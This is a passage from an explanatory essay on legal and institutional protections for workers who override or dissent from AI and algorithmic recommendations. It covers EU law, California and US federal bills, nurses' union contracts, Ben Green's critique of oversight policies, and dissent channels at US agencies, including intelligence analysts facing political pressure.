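Awareness of the bias has limits, since training prevented only some of the errors made by Skitka's two-person crews. An employer could also follow both articles and still penalize an overseer in her annual review for overriding the system. She might argue that an employee who risks dismissal for overriding a system lacks the authority and support that Article 26 requires. If a regulator agreed, it could fine the employer, but neither article would give her back her job if she had been dismissed. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but someone who thinks a lawful system got one case wrong has no breach to report.

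The duties in these articles do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably wouldn't cover the shipping office even then.

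### A shield for people who oversee gig-work algorithms

The EU's Platform Work Directive provides stronger protection. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery firms, many of which use algorithms to rate, pay and suspend workers. Article 10 (EUR-Lex) requires these companies to have enough people to oversee the algorithms' decisions, with the authority to override them. It protects these people from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. Equinet (2024), a network of European equality bodies, calls this "special protection".

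Suppose an algorithm recommends suspending a courier for late deliveries, and the overseer refuses because a bridge was closed that week. The company must not punish her for refusing, even if her manager wanted the suspension. Article 10 also gives her a partial channel for raising objections. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the company must act to prevent further infringements, which can mean changing the system or dropping it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review list this evaluation among the ways the directive goes further than the AI Act.

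This protection covers only people whose job is oversight, so a colleague in another department who notices the same mistake would need some other protection. The directive also helps couriers and drivers who lose work for exercising their rights. Once they establish facts suggesting that this happened, the company has to prove that it had another reason. But that rule covers people who perform platform work, which probably excludes an overseer in the company's office, so she may have to prove her manager's motive herself.

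A directive tells governments what to put into national law, and an employee generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws. The strength of the protection will depend on what each country enacts, and it is too early to say whether it works.

### Laws and bills for clinicians who override AI

Some American clinicians may not have the authority to override clinical software. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has said that some nurses need permission to do so, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. Healthcare Brew describes a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, in which 29% said they couldn't override AI with their own clinical judgement. Members who disliked the software may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

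State legislatures have passed few laws on the subject. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on AI in health care this year, of which 29 became law. They mostly concern chatbots, the use of AI by insurers and health care providers, and what patients must be told. A Washington law described by The Stand, a labour news site, bars AI from presenting itself as a nurse. An Illinois bill, *HB4804*, would give nurses access to the data and main factors behind a recommendation and ban admission or discharge decisions that rely on AI alone. A nurse with this information could spot a missing fact much more easily, but she would still need some other law to protect her if her manager resented her for pointing it out.

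California came closer to a full set of protections. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill on clinicians' judgement, and vetoed another on reprisals. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, AB 1979 requires health facilities and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and professional boards can act against those who break it.

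The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have let workers who care directly for patients override the AI and banned retaliation against them for overriding or relying on it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), the bill's author argued that employers were pressing staff to defer to AI that might be wrong, biased or hard to understand. Nurses and other unions supported the bill, while associations of hospitals, health plans and physicians opposed it, which shows that clinicians do not all want the same protection.

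In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the bill's opponents told senators that AI does not make decisions and that providers use it only to assist with care. This describes who has formal authority but does not answer the claim that managers press staff to agree with the software. In a more serious objection, the association's *Bill Tracker* describes the bill as prohibiting action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

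The June version of the California Legislature's bill *Health care services* (2026) bans retaliation "based solely on" an override and leaves in place the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. It seems a hospital could therefore still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, but it would have had to show more than her disagreement with the software.

Protecting both choices can also unintentionally discourage people from overriding the AI. In the earlier threshold model, halving the blame for wrongly following the AI and for wrongly overriding it raises from 92% to 100% the certainty a self-interested person needs before overriding, because the effort of overriding stays the same. A legislature that mainly wants more disagreement would have to protect overrides more strongly than compliance, or make them easier.

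Newsom did sign a more general employment law, SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027. Holland & Knight report that employers will no longer be able to discipline or dismiss workers based on software output alone, and that a human must corroborate it with other evidence, such as the employee's work. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes a call handler whose hoarse voice caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. Under SB 947, her employer could not dismiss her on that score alone. The law might also help a nurse whose employer used software to rate staff on how often they followed AI recommendations, but it would not help a nurse whose manager disliked her objections.

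### The Right to Override Act

Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal proposed a fuller set of protections in the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which they introduced on 9 October 2025 (LegiScan, 2025). Congress has not passed the bill, so it matters here mainly as a detailed design for such protections.

The bill would require employers to let health professionals override AI promptly whenever the professionals judged this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not take adverse action against a professional because of an override. Each employer would also need a committee on AI, with at least as many non-managers as managers, that would meet every quarter and suggest improvements.

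Under the bill, adverse action would include dismissal and demotion, as well as less visible ways of sidelining someone, such as a bad review, a heavier schedule, less training or a change of duties. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to ten times as much for repeated ones. The bill also covers people who decide on coverage for health plans, so it would probably have protected naviHealth's case managers when they asked for longer stays.

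The hospitals' objection is stronger against this bill than against California's, because whether an override is appropriate depends on the professional's own judgement at the time. An employer might struggle to act against someone who often overrode good recommendations for poor reasons. Patients could still sue for malpractice, but only after somebody is hurt. A narrower rule could protect every honest objection and hold overrides, which can injure a patient, to the normal professional standard. But a nurse at a bedside often has no time to object and wait, so she also needs some protection for overrides.

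The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often an individual follows or overrides AI. This would prevent monthly lists that make a lone objector conspicuous. It could also make it harder for employers to learn whose overrides tend to be right, though the bill allows reviews of how well the AI performs. The ban has an exception for legal proceedings over a violation of any law, so a nurse who claimed retaliation might still be able to use her own record as evidence.

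### Union contracts

Nurses have also bargained for protections. In February 2026, nurses at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system reached a tentative deal that their union said included AI safeguards for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). AJMC (2026), a health care journal's news service, reports that contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals also include such safeguards. A general AI safeguard does not necessarily protect a nurse who overrides an AI recommendation.

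Other contracts give nurses a say before a hospital adopts the software. Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract* describes one that involves nurses in selecting and designing new technology, including AI. This might prevent some bad recommendations, but they cannot foresee every case in which a colleague will later disagree with the software.

An older kind of clause may be more useful in a dispute. National Nurses United's *Davis nurses approve first contract* describes an agreement that gives nurses a say over new technology and includes "just-cause" discipline. Under a just-cause clause, an employer needs a good reason to punish someone, and the union can usually take the case to an independent arbitrator. If a hospital's only reason for punishing a nurse was that she had overridden the software, it would probably lose. Most American workers have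 no such clause, and their employers can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

### What an employee has to prove

The strength of a ban on reprisals depends on how it tests the employer's motive. If the ban covers only retaliation based "solely" on an override, an employer that can point to a second genuine reason may escape liability. naviHealth dismissed Amber Lynch, who said she had missed both her length-of-stay target and deadlines for filing documents. Under a "solely" test, the missed deadlines alone might have defeated her claim.

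Holland & Knight report that Newsom also considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labour commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Any such law faces this second problem, because telling retaliation from fair correction requires someone to examine whether the override was sound. An official who normally handles unpaid wages is poorly placed to do that. A panel that includes clinicians could judge this better, though one drawn from the same hospital might share its managers' views.

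Under the main US whistleblower law, which has a more generous test, a federal employee has to show only that her disclosure contributed to her punishment. Her agency, which holds the files, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A rule protecting analysts who override the model could copy this test. An employer that had recorded whether the analyst or the model was right in each dispute could meet its burden of proof if the analyst really had poor judgement.

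### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some banned decisions made by algorithms alone, some required that a person be free to override the algorithm, and some required the person's involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that research gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask, because they follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones.

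More importantly, he argues that a policy that relies on an overseer leaves the flawed algorithm in place but lets a government agency claim that it is safe because a person has the final say. The agency can then adopt systems it could not otherwise have defended. When one of them causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who failed to override it. An employee with authority to override but no time, information or protection would be worse off than one with no authority, because she would be blamed for harm she had no real chance to prevent.

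Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This moves the burden of proof from the person who doubts a recommendation to the agency that wants to use the algorithm.

Overseers do catch some errors, as the Allegheny County hotline workers did. This doesn't contradict Green, who objects to relying on oversight where nobody has shown that it works. The hotline study is the kind of evidence he wants, although it came after the county had adopted the tool.

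Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective oversight requires an overseer to have enough power over the system and its effects, enough access to information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An employee who fears for her job may have the power and information but intend mainly to stay out of trouble. On this view, protection from reprisal is part of effective oversight, which supports adding it to laws like the AI Act. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that institutions should be designed to assume overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, with checks on them as well as on the AI.

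Green's standard also faces a practical objection. Unaided officials make bad decisions too, and agencies don't have to prove that officials are accurate before employing them. If an algorithm with weak oversight would still make fewer serious errors than current staff, a strict demand for evidence could delay an improvement. This objection is stronger where outcomes are easy to measure than where mistakes stay hidden.

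Lawmakers can address blame separately. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, selected or deployed a clinical AI system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it broke the chain of responsibility for the harm. Defendants could still have presented evidence of other people's share of the fault. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither this clause nor the ban on retaliation became law.

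Protections for dissent could give false reassurance, as oversight rules can. An office that bans reprisals might cite a lack of recorded objections as proof that its analysts agreed with the model, when they had stayed silent because they did not trust the ban to protect them.

### The State Department and the nuclear regulator

Two US agencies have offered formal channels for dissent for about half a century. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Employees can use it to send disagreements over foreign policy to senior officials, and the department's policy planning staff must arrange a reply. The department's rules forbid reprisals.

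In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state received the warning, but the government fell the next month, which left very little time to act on it. Using the channel can also draw attention to the people who dissent. When about a thousand employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said that they should "get with the program or they can go".

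In early 2025, hundreds of diplomats and aid officials signed a protest against the dismantling of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, but the dismantling went ahead. That year the State Department also added "fidelity" to the qualities on which it judges diplomats for promotion. A promotion board could reasonably take fidelity to mean carrying out policy faithfully after arguing against it in private, but a diplomat deciding whether to sign a dissent cannot be sure that the board will read it that way.

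The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, has a more demanding procedure for technical disagreements. An employee files a written Differing Professional Opinion, and a small panel examines it. The panel normally includes one member from a list that the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides and gives reasons. The employee can appeal the decision and ask the commission to publish the records.

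Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme in 2013 to argue that new information about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. A panel examined his case and disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Others may think the panel was wrong, but several qualified people had to study Peck's evidence and explain their answer, which does not happen for the shipping analyst under the four o'clock rule.

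The commission has also asked employees about their experience with its dissent procedures, and its reviews found that some feared reprisals or believed they had suffered them, for example through worse appraisals or lost promotions. Some may have mistaken an ordinary disappointment for punishment, but even mistaken accounts can deter colleagues. Comparing the appraisals of employees who filed dissents with those of similar colleagues who did not would give better evidence of whether reprisals happened.

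The commission came under pressure in 2025. In May, President Trump ordered it to set deadlines for its decisions, including no more than 18 months for a new reactor, and in June he dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson. Neither step was aimed at the dissent programme, but a panel needs time to study an objection, and a manager with a fixed deadline has more reason to see that time as a delay.

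### The ombudsman and the limits of whistleblower law

US intelligence analysts can take complaints of bias or political pressure to an ombudsman, an official who investigates them from outside the analyst's chain of command. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to Congress on analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had altered or delayed some analysis of Russia, and that some analysts of China had been reluctant to describe Chinese actions as interference because they disagreed with the administration's policies. An ombudsman may therefore find fault with analysts as well as their superiors.

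In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) points out that the ombudsman works inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and reports up the chain that may be applying the pressure. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under Presidents Biden and Trump, proposes giving the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and a direct line to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

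Whistleblower law rarely fits a difference of judgement. It protects disclosures of things such as lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The 1998 law that lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An analytic disagreement is not quite a policy disagreement, but it is not obviously a report of wrongdoing either.

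The shipping analyst could argue that an unguarded port is a specific danger to the public. One message from a fairly new source would be weak evidence, and the head of the desk could answer that he had considered it. Her case would be much stronger if he had ordered her to remove the message because a minister wanted good news. She would then be reporting an abuse of authority, and her protection would not depend on whether the port was in danger.

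An agency can also end an analyst's career without criticising her work, by revoking the security clearance she needs to do it. The law forbids doing this in retaliation for a protected disclosure. But Curlee notes that an employee who alleges such retaliation appeals to an advisory panel, whose findings the agency head can ignore. Courts offer limited help, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

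### Political pressure on US analysts in 2025 and 2026

Several US intelligence officials lost their posts or clearances in 2025 after reaching or defending unwelcome conclusions. The pressure on them was political, and AI did not cause it.

The clearest case concerns the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against its alleged members, which would be easier to justify if Venezuela's government directed the gang. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes how the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, concluded in February 2025 that this was unlikely. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked for a revision so that nobody could use the assessment "against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president). The new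 version softened the language but kept the judgement. It also recorded a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members reach the United States.

In May, soon after the assessment became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff said on social media that they were "Biden holdovers" removed for "politicizing intelligence". The dismissals could have been fair correction if officials had shown that the assessment's reasoning was faulty, but on the published evidence they look much more like marginalisation. The council had reconsidered its judgement and kept it, and the administration could have cited the FBI's dissent if it found that more convincing.

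Curlee describes a wider pattern. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officials who had made public statements about Russian election interference. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked 37 more, including a leading Russia expert's, and the administration dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose assessments of damage from US strikes on Iran had contradicted the president. The CIA later retracted 19 finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism. Its director said the reports failed to meet standards of objectivity.

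The administration maintains that it is restoring objectivity after years of political misuse. Curlee accepts that part of its case has merit. When Ratcliffe's CIA reviewed the 2016 assessment of Russian interference in that year's election, it found that officials had rushed the work and that the agency's former leaders had included a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. Curlee replies that a bipartisan Senate committee had upheld the assessment, and that a legitimate review did not require taking away people's clearances and livelihoods. She opposes these policies and was writing opinion, but she says she commissioned the Tren de Aragua assessment while at the White House, so her account of that is firsthand.

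According to Just Security, analysts may stop using footnotes, alternative text and ombudsmen because they do not want to be seen dissenting. A reader could then mistake a report without footnotes for one that everyone agreed on.

Just Security proposes an independent board to hear complaints that officials have manipulated or suppressed analysis. Curlee would make the panel's findings on clearances binding and require officials to give written reasons when they recall or substantially revise an assessment. She would also require the government to notify Congress when it removes the council's chair, and the ombudsman to review the decision. Congress would learn of the next such dismissal but could not reverse it.
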